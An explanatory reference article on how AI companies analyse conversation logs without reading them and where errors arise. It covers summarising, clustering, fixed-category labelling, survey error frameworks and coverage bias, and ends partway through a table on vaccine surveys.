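# Error sources in privacy-preserving analysis of AI conversation logs

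## How are AI conversation logs analysed without people reading them?

A conversation log is the stored record of what a user and an AI assistant wrote to each other. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, study these logs to learn what people use the assistants for and how some people misuse them. In much of this work, a language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it or assigns it to a category, and the analysts see only counts and descriptions of groups. This is usually called privacy-preserving analysis.

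An analyst who relies on a model's description of a conversation usually cannot check that description against the original text, so an early mistake can reach a published figure unnoticed. Anyone judging such a figure needs to know how the conversations were processed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their methods in detail, and the methods differ considerably.

### What companies want from the logs

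One reason to analyse conversation logs is to learn how people use chatbots. Surveys can ask them, but Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point to bias in such self-reports. Their study of ChatGPT messages found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) analysed one million Claude conversations and found that over 10% were about building web and mobile applications.

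Safety teams also use these logs, because tests before release can only look for problems that somebody thought of, and some abuse is invisible in any single conversation. Clio, Anthropic's analysis tool, found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it. Anthropic also ran Clio to catch harms that nobody had predicted, first after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and again before that year's US elections.

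A third use is to check the safety classifiers, the automatic systems that flag or block harmful conversations. A model scores every conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is, and analysts compare the average score in each group of similar conversations with the share that the classifiers flagged. A high score with few flags suggests that the classifiers missed harm, while a low score with many flags suggests false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. This comparison relies on the model's concern scores being correct, but they are also automatic labels.

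In ordinary research, the aim is for nobody to read even a sample of the conversations. Users tell assistants private things about themselves and their employers, and reading the logs is repetitive and sometimes distressing. There are also far too many messages for any team to read. According to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion a week by July 2025, or about 30,000 a second. People do still read some conversations. A small number of Anthropic employees may open them to enforce the company's rules or audit its safety systems, and Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries by hand on 200 conversations.

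### Clio, step by step

Tamkin and colleagues cannot print Claude users' chats in a paper, so they illustrate Clio with WildChat, a public dataset of about one million conversations. Its creators gave free access to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, to people who agreed to make their chats public. One of these people asked for a social media caption for a reel (a short video) titled "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?" Clio processes this request as follows.

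An analysis starts with a set of conversations, typically a random sample. The 2024 usage study drew its million conversations from one week of October traffic. An analyst can also narrow the set first. For the election work, a model classified each conversation by whether it had anything to do with US politics or voting, and only the conversations it marked as relevant were analysed further.

**Attributes.** For each conversation, Clio then records several attributes, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can count the turns. A model determines the attributes that require reading the conversation, such as its language or concern score.

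**Summary.** The summary is a facet that briefly answers an open question, such as what the user's overall request is. Most of the later steps depend on it. In 2024 Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, wrote it under instructions to use at most two sentences, always write in English, leave out proper nouns and personal details, and assume neither good nor bad faith. The caption request was about video marketing, but the summary described it as a request for a caption on "the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses". The change is slight, but the grouping and naming steps use the summary without checking the conversation, so they cannot correct it.

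An embedding model converts each summary into a list of numbers so that software can group the summaries by meaning. Clio uses 768 numbers per summary. They act as coordinates, like the two that fix a point on a flat map, but in a space with many more dimensions, where a computer can still measure the distance between points. The model has learned from more than a billion pairs of texts to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A summary about a caption for a reel should therefore be near one about a line of text to go under a holiday photo, even if the two share few words, and far from one about a broken dishwasher.

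**Grouping.** Clio sorts the points with k-means, a standard method for dividing points into *k* groups, where *k* is a number the analyst chooses. The procedure places *k* provisional centres among the points and assigns every point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it, reassigns the points, and goes on in this way until little changes. What it tries to make small is the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

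$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2,$$

where $C_j$ is the *j*-th group and $\mu_j$ its centre. Each resulting group is a cluster: a set of conversations placed together because their summaries are similar.

K-means assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. It also always produces *k* clusters, even where the points form one continuous spread, which is how Tamkin and colleagues describe the range of conversations people have with Claude. They set *k*, which can reach many thousands, according to the size of the sample. They keep the exact values secret because a spammer who knew them could work out how much activity would stay below the level at which it forms its own cluster.

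A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, both meant to distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The reel request is now in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". The name doesn't mention small businesses, which is right if most of the other captions were about something else.

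Nobody can survey thousands of clusters at once, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions, uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and asks Claude to propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the parent that fits it best, and renames the parents based on their contents. The process repeats until a manageable number of top-level categories remains. The caption cluster went into "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", which went into "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs", so a request for a single caption is counted under digital marketing.

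**Display.** Finally, the analyst views the clusters as a tree or a two-dimensional map, and can colour them by another facet, such as language, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the facets and summaries.

### Research runs and safety runs

Clio operates in two modes, and it is easy to read a claim about one as a claim about the other.

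In a research run, Clio applies an aggregation threshold, showing a cluster only if it contains a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of different accounts. In the cluster audit that follows, a model rereads each cluster's name and description, and Clio removes any cluster that reveals private information. The results are not linked to individual users. The 2024 paper's research also excluded business customers, meaning those on the Team and Enterprise plans and those who use the API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software.

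Safety runs drop both the threshold and the audit, because a tool for catching people who break the rules would be of little use if it hid small groups and their members. Authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and read conversations flagged as violations. These runs also include some API traffic. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, an undated help page, describes this as "a different version of Clio".

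| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Describe how people use Claude | Find and stop violations of the rules |
| Small clusters | Hidden | Visible |
| Cluster audit | Yes | No |
| Link to accounts | None | Yes, for authorised staff |
| Traffic in the 2024 paper | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | The same, plus some API traffic |

Tamkin and colleagues mention only the threshold and the audit as missing from safety runs, so the instruction to leave personal details out of summaries presumably still applies. They also say that Anthropic does not punish accounts automatically based on a cluster, and that a person checks first. Neither mode covers organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data.

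This difference limits what can be concluded from either kind of run. Anthropic tested privacy in the research mode, so the results are weak evidence about privacy in safety runs. Clio's discoveries of abuse came from safety runs, and a research run might have missed some of them. The search-keyword operation involved a large cluster and many accounts, so it would probably have cleared a threshold. The unauthorised resale of access to Claude involved only "several accounts" and may well have fallen below it.

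### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's researchers classified individual messages instead of summarising and clustering conversations. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and picked one message from each. A tool named Privacy Filter removed personal details, and a model then assigned each message to categories the researchers had defined beforehand. No one on the team saw the original or cleaned messages.

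Privacy Filter changes the text much less than Clio's summariser does. It replaces names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and similar details with tags, and leaves the rest of the wording as the user wrote it. In OpenAI's example email, it removes the sender, recipient, launch date and file number, but the reader can still tell that someone is following up on a meeting about a product launch. OpenAI made a version of the tool freely available on 22 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026) and uses a specially trained version itself.

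A message can be meaningless without the ones before it. Chatterji and colleagues give the invented example of a user who types "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The model therefore also receives up to ten earlier messages, each cut off at 5,000 characters. It then classifies the message separately by whether it is likely to be part of paid work, by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is merely expressing a thought or feeling, and by which of 24 topics it concerns. The published charts combine these topics into seven groups, such as Writing, Practical Guidance and Technical Help. The most detailed scheme has 333 categories and comes from O*NET, a US government survey of what people do in their jobs. The model also rates the quality of the interaction, for which it receives the next two messages as well.

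Each answer is a label, which is a category or score that a model gives to a message or conversation. Because the labels come from a fixed list, they cannot contain a user's name or secrets, whereas a free-text description might. But analysts learn only what the list covers. For example, none of OpenAI's 24 topics is a form of misuse, so a request for a thousand fake product reviews would presumably be grouped with legitimate requests under one of the writing topics.

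The main trade-off is that clustering is better for discovery and fixed categories are better for counting. Clustering revealed the keyword operation because researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. With fixed categories, the question stays the same each month, so a rise from 53% to 73% has a definite meaning. Researchers can also test the labels against human judgement on public data, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Cluster sizes are poorer statistics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters, and that small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several. It recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence, the share of conversations that show a given behaviour, and clusters to get a sense of what those categories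 contain.

In practice, analysts can combine fixed categories with clustering. Clio's language and concern facets were fixed categories from the start, and an analyst can overlay them on the clusters. The main choice is whether the headline figure comes from the fixed categories or the clusters.

### The systems in 2026

OpenAI has turned its one-off study into a regular publication, *Signals individual data*. The version updated on 26 October 2026 covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. A separate series covers organisations. In the first version of the dataset, which ran to December 2025, OpenAI labelled 100,000 messages a month with the same prompts as in the 2025 paper. It also added random noise to the results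 for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what is published.

Other companies have done similar work. In 2024, for example, Suri and colleagues sorted 80,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, into 25 broad categories.

Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", but the design is still recognisable. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, and the tool tallies the multiple-choice and numerical answers and clusters the open-ended ones. It drops clusters that are too small or, as Anthropic now explains, merges them with others, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

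The input data have changed more. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that its Economic Index, a series on AI and work, now samples conversations every day, while earlier editions used seven-day samples. The index also covers API traffic, which Anthropic says comes mostly from businesses, as well as Claude Code and Cowork, where Claude carries out long tasks with less supervision. The 2024 paper excluded business customers, but this is no longer a general rule in Anthropic's research, so readers have to check each study.

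The detailed account of safety runs still dates from 2024. The privacy threat model that Anthropic published in August 2026, a list of ways released data might expose someone, explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool. When a research run reveals violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team.

Outsiders first used the tool in a pilot. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received only aggregated results. The studies again excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers.

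The pilot also showed that when Claude reads conversations on researchers' behalf, the results depend heavily on how the researchers word their questions. Anthropic's staff normally revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because every new look at Claude data would have required another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare the answers with the actual conversations. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative chat, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. In the Oxford study, Anthropic withdrew the results for one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had led Claude to misdescribe the conversations.

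## What does survey research say about where errors come from?

A badly phrased prompt probably spoiled the Oxford result, but figures about AI use can be wrong for many other reasons. A poll can likewise mislead because the list of phone numbers was out of date, because busy people didn't answer, or because the question was confusing, and readers can't tell which from the published percentage. Since the 1940s, survey researchers have developed a framework called total survey error, which divides the gap between an estimate and the truth according to the step at which it arises. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call it the central organising structure of their field.

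### Seven sources of error

The usual account of survey error, which Robert Groves and colleagues set out in 2009, divides errors into two kinds. Representation errors concern whom the data describe, and measurement errors concern what researchers record about them. Eliminating one kind doesn't correct the other.

The representation side starts from the target population, meaning everyone the conclusion should describe. Researchers can rarely reach all of these people, so they work from a frame, such as a list of addresses. Coverage error arises when the frame differs from the target population. The textbook chapter *Overview of surveys* gives the example of a survey of US adults by mailing address, which misses people who are homeless or in prison. Sampling error arises because researchers question only part of the frame. Some of this error is random, since each draw picks different people,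 and some is systematic if the method gives certain people too small a chance of selection. Nonresponse error arises when people who refuse differ from those who answer. Researchers often try to correct these errors by weighting. If too few young people took part, for instance, they might count each young respondent one and a half times. Unsuitable weights introduce a further error, called adjustment error.

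The measurement side covers the steps that turn an idea into a number. A question lacks validity if it doesn't capture the idea. For example, a researcher who wants to know how people watch television series, but asks only how many TV sets they own, will miss viewing on phones. Response error is the difference between the true answer and the one a person gives, which may arise because they have forgotten or are embarrassed. Processing error occurs after the person answers, for example when a coder puts a written answer in the wrong category.

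### Bias, variance and an invented example

To see how much such errors matter, suppose that people hold 10,000,000 conversations a month with an AI assistant, from 1,000,000 accounts. In 10,000 of the conversations (0.1%), the user seeks help with fraud. These 10,000 come from 500 accounts (0.05% of all accounts), an average of 20 per account. A real company would have to estimate these figures.

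An estimate can miss the truth through bias, which is systematic, or through variance, which is random. Matthew Salganik explains the difference in *The total survey error framework*, part of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, by imagining 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. The bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value. The variance describes how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. If $p$ is the true prevalence and $\hat p$ the estimate, the mean squared error combines the two:

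$$\text{MSE}=E[(\hat p-p)^2]=(E[\hat p]-p)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Here $E$ is the average over all the repetitions. The formula comes from writing each estimate's error as the sum of two differences, the estimate minus the average estimate and the average estimate minus the truth, then squaring that sum and averaging over the repetitions. The cross term disappears because the first difference averages to zero.

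Suppose that in the invented example a model labels conversations and, on average, records 0.15% of them as fraud instead of the true 0.1%. The bias is 0.05 percentage points. With a random sample of 100,000 conversations, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.012 points, and the total error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 0.051. A sample ten times as large cuts the standard error to 0.004 points but the total error only to 0.050, because nearly all of the error is bias, which a larger sample doesn't reduce.

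Some bias can still be worth accepting in exchange for a larger sample. Suppose faultless human readers checked 10,000 random conversations from the same invented month. They would find about ten cases of fraud, and their unbiased estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. A model that recorded 0.11% on average would typically be off by only 0.01 points when applied to a million conversations. The better choice depends on the size of the model's bias, which the analyst cannot determine from the model's output alone. An ordinary margin of error covers only sampling error, so the analyst with the 0.15% figure could publish a narrow interval that excludes the true rate.

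Groves and Lyberg observe that even most ordinary surveys do not use the costly designs needed to estimate each component of error. They see the framework's lasting value in planning, where it helps researchers balance errors against costs. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes itself as the first to put every component on a common scale.

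### When traces replace answers

Conversation logs are what Biemer and Amaya, in *Total Error Frameworks for Found Data*, call found data, meaning data collected mainly for a purpose other than statistics. Several researchers have adapted the total survey error framework to such data.

Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020), in *Total error in a big data world*, developed a Total Error Framework to cover many kinds of big data and to let researchers compare errors in that data with errors in surveys. They applied it to the floor area of American homes, comparing answers from a 2015 survey of household energy use with figures from three commercial databases, including one from the property website Zillow.

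In *Data Quality and Inference Errors*, Biemer treats a dataset as a table and divides its total error into row, column and cell errors. In a table of conversation logs, each row might be a conversation and each column something recorded about it, such as its topic. Row errors include missing rows, multiple rows for the same person, and rows for something outside the target population, such as a computer program. To count people, an analyst should give each of a person's $d$ rows a weight of $1/d$. A column error occurs when a column's contents don't match its heading. In Biemer's example, a column was supposed to show whether a tweet used any of seven words for cannabis, but the software had searched for only two. A cell error is a single wrong or missing value.

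*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest adaptation for online behaviour. It keeps Groves's division between representation and measurement but replaces answers with traces, the records people leave by using a platform. In its running example, a researcher estimates approval of the US president from what people write online. Platform affordances error arises because the platform's design and customs affect what people write. Trace selection error occurs when a search for "Trump" finds posts about trump cards and misses those that say only "the president". The same search can also cause user selection error by excluding whole groups of people, such as teenagers who use another name for him. Trace augmentation error arises when software labels some of the remaining posts incorrectly, for example by marking a negative post as positive.

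Clio's 2024 election analysis carried a similar risk. If the model that identified political conversations missed one, the later analysis left out that conversation and possibly its user.

Studying traces, such as conversation logs, instead of survey answers removes some errors and enlarges others. People writing to an assistant usually don't have a researcher in mind, so they have no reason to try to please one, and analysts see what people did instead of what they remember doing. But analysts have to work out what people meant from text written for another purpose, and they can't reword a confusing question in advance as a survey researcher can.

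Sampling also becomes less of a constraint. Sen and colleagues note that researchers can often reach a platform's entire sampling frame, and a company that stores its own logs is in an even better position. But nonresponse becomes harder to see. A pollster knows how many people refused, while a person who avoids mentioning a subject on a platform leaves no record of doing so, and the analyst can't distinguish them from someone who never joined.

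### How pollsters apply the framework to AI

A task force on AI at the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, used the total survey error framework to examine where AI reduces errors and where it adds them (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, 2026). For example, an AI interviewer might persuade more people to finish a survey, which would lower nonresponse error, but wording follow-up questions differently for each person would make their answers harder to compare. Yan (2026), in *Responsible AI to Advance Survey Design and Data Collection*, also recommends the framework for judging the errors that AI removes and those it introduces.

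The closest match to log analysis in the AAPOR report is the use of models to sort written survey answers into categories. Rothschild and colleagues class mistakes in this work as processing error. They rate AI analysis as high-risk and already common, and say that researchers adopted it with comparatively little scrutiny. They recommend four checks:

- **Validity:** whether the model is doing the intended task or a similar-looking one.
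- **Performance:** how well it does the task, for example how often it agrees with human coders.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the results change with small changes to the prompt, the data or the choice of model.
- **Reliability:** whether the same process gives the same findings when someone repeats it.

Good performance on one task is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Rothschild and colleagues cite a study of answers about the most important political issue, in which the best model came within one percentage point of human coders' accuracy across 50 categories. In another study, of Germans' reasons for taking part in surveys, only a model with extra training for the task did well enough. Reliability matters most when measuring trends. If a model classifies new answers every week, its behaviour may drift, which can look like a change in public opinion. Rothschild and colleagues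 suggest detecting drift by periodically running the model on a fixed set of old answers. A company that tracks ChatGPT or Claude use month by month could do the same with a fixed set of conversations.

When a model generates the answers and no human takes part, Rothschild and colleagues consider the result basically outside the total survey error framework, which assumes a human respondent. Conversation logs fall somewhere in between, because they usually record real people who weren't answering a survey.

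### Mapping the errors onto log analysis

Sen and colleagues have since adapted the framework to simulated survey respondents, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) introduces "total evaluation error" for studies in which language models do the scoring. This is the nearest published work, but it deals with benchmarks and text labelling. No published study appears to apply total survey error directly to Clio, OpenAI's classifiers or similar systems, so the mapping below is this reference's own.

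| Error | Step of log analysis | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Choosing which accounts and products to include | OpenAI's Signals data leave out enterprise accounts and Codex |
| Sampling | Drawing conversations from the frame | Clio's 2024 usage study drew on one week in October, which may not resemble the rest of the year |
| Nonresponse | Losing conversations that customers withhold | Some organisations' agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data |
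| Adjustment | Weighting the counts | An analyst weights conversations so that each account counts as one person, but a family shares a login (invented) |
| Validity | Writing the questions and categories | OpenAI's 24 topics include no form of misuse |
| Response | What the user tells the assistant | A fraudster says that a scam email is for staff training (invented) |
| Processing: summary | Describing the conversation | Clio's summary turned "video marketing" into "digital marketing" |
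| Processing: label | Assigning a category or score | Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters |
| Processing: cluster | Grouping the summaries | K-means assigns a conversation to its nearest cluster even if it fits none |
| Processing: publication | Protecting privacy | In a research run, the aggregation threshold might have hidden the few accounts that resold access to Claude |

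In a survey, representation and measurement are largely separate until the final calculation. A respondent whose answer is badly coded still counts towards the total. In Clio, a measurement error can become a representation error. If an odd summary puts a conversation in a very small cluster, the threshold may remove the cluster, and the conversation with it, from the published results.

A proposal for checking censuses offers a compact way to keep track of such losses. In *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026), the error for one person is

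$$E=(1-I)+I\,D,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the census captures the person and 0 if it misses them, and $D$ is 1 if it records them at the wrong address. Each of the 10,000 fraud conversations in the invented example can likewise escape the count in two ways: the analysis never includes it, or includes it and records it as something else. The formula does not cover the opposite mistake, recording a harmless conversation as fraud. With 9,990,000 harmless conversations in the example, even a low rate of such mistakes could outweigh all the losses.

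### Where the analogy is weak

In a survey, response error has a clear meaning because the researcher asked a question that has a true answer. Users in conversation logs aren't answering a researcher's question. If a user requests a letter that appears to come from a bank, the log may not contain enough to show whether it is for a novel or a fraud, and then even a careful summary or label can't recover the purpose. Analysts do ask questions, but they put them to a model that reads the conversation, not to the user.

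The assistant also influences what it later helps to measure. Biemer describes a similar problem with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches. It worked well from 2009 to 2011, but its estimates for the 2012–13 season were almost double the official US figures. One explanation is that Google had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who typed "fever" or "cough", which increased the searches the system was counting. Biemer compares this to an interviewer who tells coughing respondents that they might have flu and then asks whether they think they have it. Similarly, an assistant that ends its replies by offering to draft an email will get more requests for emails, and one that refuses certain requests will teach some users to disguise them.

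**Accounts and people.** Survey researchers choose whom to contact and know, at least roughly, whom they have reached. Sen and colleagues warn that a platform user does not always represent one member of the target population. One person can open many accounts, several people can share one, and a program can run an account by itself. The 500 accounts in the invented example could belong to 500 unconnected people or to a gang of five.

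**A language model as the instrument.** Survey organisations employ many interviewers and coders, and some of their individual habits cancel out. In log analysis, one model may read every conversation. Biemer writes the recorded value as the true value plus a systematic error $b$ that depends on the source and a random error $e$ that differs from case to case. If a speed sensor reads 4 miles an hour too low, averaging over thousands of cars removes the random error but leaves the average 4 miles an hour too low. Similarly, if a model tends to label fiction about fraud as real fraud, averaging over more conversations will not remove that error.

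Messing measured how much the choice of model can matter. Three models judged 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including their differing reactions to particular responses and prompt wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Two terms of Messing's formula show why a large dataset is no protection:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M},$$

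where $N$ is the number of items and $M$ the number of judging models. With a million conversations and one model, the first term almost vanishes and the second stays at full size. Messing's simulations accordingly found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew. The 73% comes from one benchmark, where most responses were plainly safe and the judges disagreed about a few borderline ones, so the share for conversation logs could be quite different.

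Clio adds a complication because Claude takes part in the conversations, analyses them and audits the results. Rothschild and colleagues caution against "LLMs all the way down", where models are the main judges of other models' work, partly because models tend to prefer model-written text. The nearest equivalent in a survey would be an interviewer who also coded the answers and audited the coding.

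Models are easier to test repeatedly than human respondents, who will remember a question when asked it again. Analysts can run a model on the same conversation many times, change the prompt's wording, or substitute another model. In Messing's safety test, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. But repeated runs only measure consistency, and three models can agree on the same wrong answer. Detecting such shared errors requires comparing the models' labels with correct labels that are already known.

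## Which users and conversations are missing from the data?

Even a model that labels every conversation correctly can describe only the conversations it receives. Companies remove many conversations before an analysis starts, often for good reasons such as privacy or a customer's contract, and they have no record of others. These gaps cause coverage error if the missing conversations differ from the rest. People who misuse an assistant may be especially likely to be missing, partly because companies ban them.

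### What the published analyses leave out

Chatterji and colleagues studied only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so their data contain nothing from the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. They also removed:

- people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- people who gave their age as under 18
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- conversations that users had deleted
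- deactivated and banned accounts.

ChatGPT opened to people without accounts in April 2024, but the researchers' dataset included messages from logged-out users only from March 2025. The researchers therefore excluded these users from every month for consistency.

Some of the paper's best-known figures cover people who were excluded from its sample. The researchers had an exact count of messages on the consumer plans, about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, and used their sample to estimate that 27% were for work. Their figure of 716 million work messages a day therefore assumes that people outside the sample use ChatGPT for work as often as people in it.

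OpenAI's Signals series, which leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, began with almost the same exclusion rules. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the first release excluded opted-out users, minors, deleted conversations, and deactivated and banned accounts. It also included only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which presumably rules out people who never log in.

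Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers and organisations with zero-retention agreements from their research runs of Clio. They mention the organisations with these agreements only as an example, so they may have excluded other accounts too.

| Missing from the data | ChatGPT study (2025) | Signals (first release) | Clio research runs (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
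| API or coding agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users who opted out of training | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Self-reported minors | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Logged-out users | Yes | Presumably | Not mentioned |
| Deleted conversations | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Deactivated or banned accounts | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Zero-retention customers | Outside the plans studied | Outside the plans studied | Yes |

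Tamkin and colleagues published no results from the API traffic in Clio's safety runs, and all the cases of abuse they describe come from Free and Pro accounts. This gap is notable because the API is designed for automated use, which would help anyone who wants to send thousands of scam messages.

### Why banned accounts matter

Companies ban accounts for the same behaviour that a study of misuse tries to count. If a study leaves out those accounts, it will underestimate how common misuse is. As a company gets better at catching misuse, less of it remains in the data, and the underestimate grows.

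The remaining accounts probably differ from the banned ones in how they misuse the assistant, as well as how often. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic generally does not remove an account for a single request for sexually explicit content, but that it removed one network of accounts producing such content because the accounts were coordinated. If OpenAI acts similarly, excluding banned accounts mainly removes persistent and organised offenders, and leaves people who broke a rule once or have not been caught.

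This exclusion could also distort a trend. Suppose a company samples conversations from the past two years and drops every account it has since banned. It has had two years to catch people who broke its rules in the first month, but only days to catch those who broke them last week. Misuse would therefore appear to rise even if it had stayed level.

Deleted conversations may also skew the data. Someone who used a conversation to plan a fraud has a motive to delete it, but so does someone who asked about an embarrassing illness. It is therefore hard to guess how much misuse deletion removes from the data.

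Leaving out banned accounts was reasonable for the ChatGPT study, because Chatterji and colleagues wanted to know how people use the product, not how often they misuse it. Even if those accounts had sent 1% of all messages, excluding them could not have changed the share of messages about writing by more than one percentage point. But that 1% could contain most of the fraud, so the absence of fraud from the study's results is not evidence that fraud is rare.

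### How large the error can be

The size of a coverage error depends on how many conversations are missing and how different they are. Survey researchers combine the two in a short formula:

$$\text{coverage bias}=w\,(\bar Y_c-\bar Y_e),$$

where $w$ is the excluded share of the target population, $\bar Y_c$ is the mean among the covered conversations and $\bar Y_e$ is the mean among the excluded ones. If $Y$ is 1 for a fraud conversation and 0 for any other, each mean is simply a fraud rate. The formula follows from the fact that the true rate is a weighted average of the two groups, $(1-w)\bar Y_c+w\bar Y_e$. Subtracting that average from $\bar Y_c$ leaves the bias.

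In the invented example, the true fraud rate is 0.1%. Suppose that the company excludes 20% of the 10,000,000 conversations, and that these 2,000,000 hold 4,000 of the 10,000 fraud cases. The fraud rate among the excluded conversations is 0.2%. The other 8,000,000 conversations hold 6,000 cases, a rate of 0.075%, so the bias is

$$0.2\times(0.075\%-0.2\%)=-0.025\text{ percentage points}.$$

Even an analyst who classified every covered conversation correctly would report a fraud rate one quarter too low. The count would be 40% too low, at 6,000 cases instead of 10,000. The error in the rate is smaller because excluding conversations reduces the total as well as the number of frauds.

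A small exclusion can bias the estimate more than a large one. If the same 4,000 cases were in only 2% of the conversations, as they might be if the company had excluded only banned accounts, the covered rate would be 0.061% and the bias −0.039 percentage points. If the excluded 20% held only 2,000 cases, in proportion to its share of conversations, there would be no bias.

Different exclusions can also bias the measured rate in opposite directions. Leaving out banned accounts lowers the measured rate of fraud, but leaving out business customers raises it if they commit less fraud than other users. The company can calculate $w$ by counting the conversations it excludes, but to estimate $\bar Y_e$ it must analyse some of them, and its agreements with customers forbid analysing certain ones.

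### Why a larger sample does not help

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows why even billions of messages usually do not make up for gaps in a company's data. Meng compares sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for any size of pot if someone has stirred it. Random selection is the equivalent of stirring, and without it, a larger sample is a poor remedy for the gaps.

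Meng's central result is an identity, meaning that it holds exactly for any dataset:

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma.$$

The left side is the error, the difference between the average in the $n$ recorded cases and the average in the whole population of $N$. On the right side, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the cases vary. The square root depends on how much of the population is missing, and is zero only when no cases are missing. $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and having the trait being measured. If people who commit fraud are less likely to be in the data, $\rho$ is negative.

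In the invented example, the square root is 0.5, because 2,000,000 conversations are missing and 8,000,000 are present, and $\sigma$ is about 0.032. An error of −0.025 percentage points then corresponds to a correlation of about −0.016. Most researchers would treat such a weak correlation as no relationship at all. To show how much harm it does, Meng calculates an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. For large populations it is approximately

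$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

In the example, this means that eight million perfectly labelled conversations would measure the fraud rate no better than about 16,000 drawn at random from all ten million. An analyst who treated the eight million as a random sample would be very confident in a wrong answer, because the calculated 95% margin of error would be only 0.002 points.

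Meng's example compares a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election. The comparison suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

A larger population makes the problem worse. Random sampling keeps the correlation $\rho$ to roughly $1/\sqrt N$, which shrinks as the population grows. For the 18 billion messages that ChatGPT users sent each week in mid-2025, that is about 0.000007. A rule such as "leave out banned accounts" does nothing to keep $\rho$ near that level.

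**The vaccine surveys.** Researchers can rarely measure $\rho$, because this requires knowing the truth about the whole population. The US vaccination campaign was an exception. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how many adults had received a first dose.

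| Survey | Approximate size | Where it found people | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
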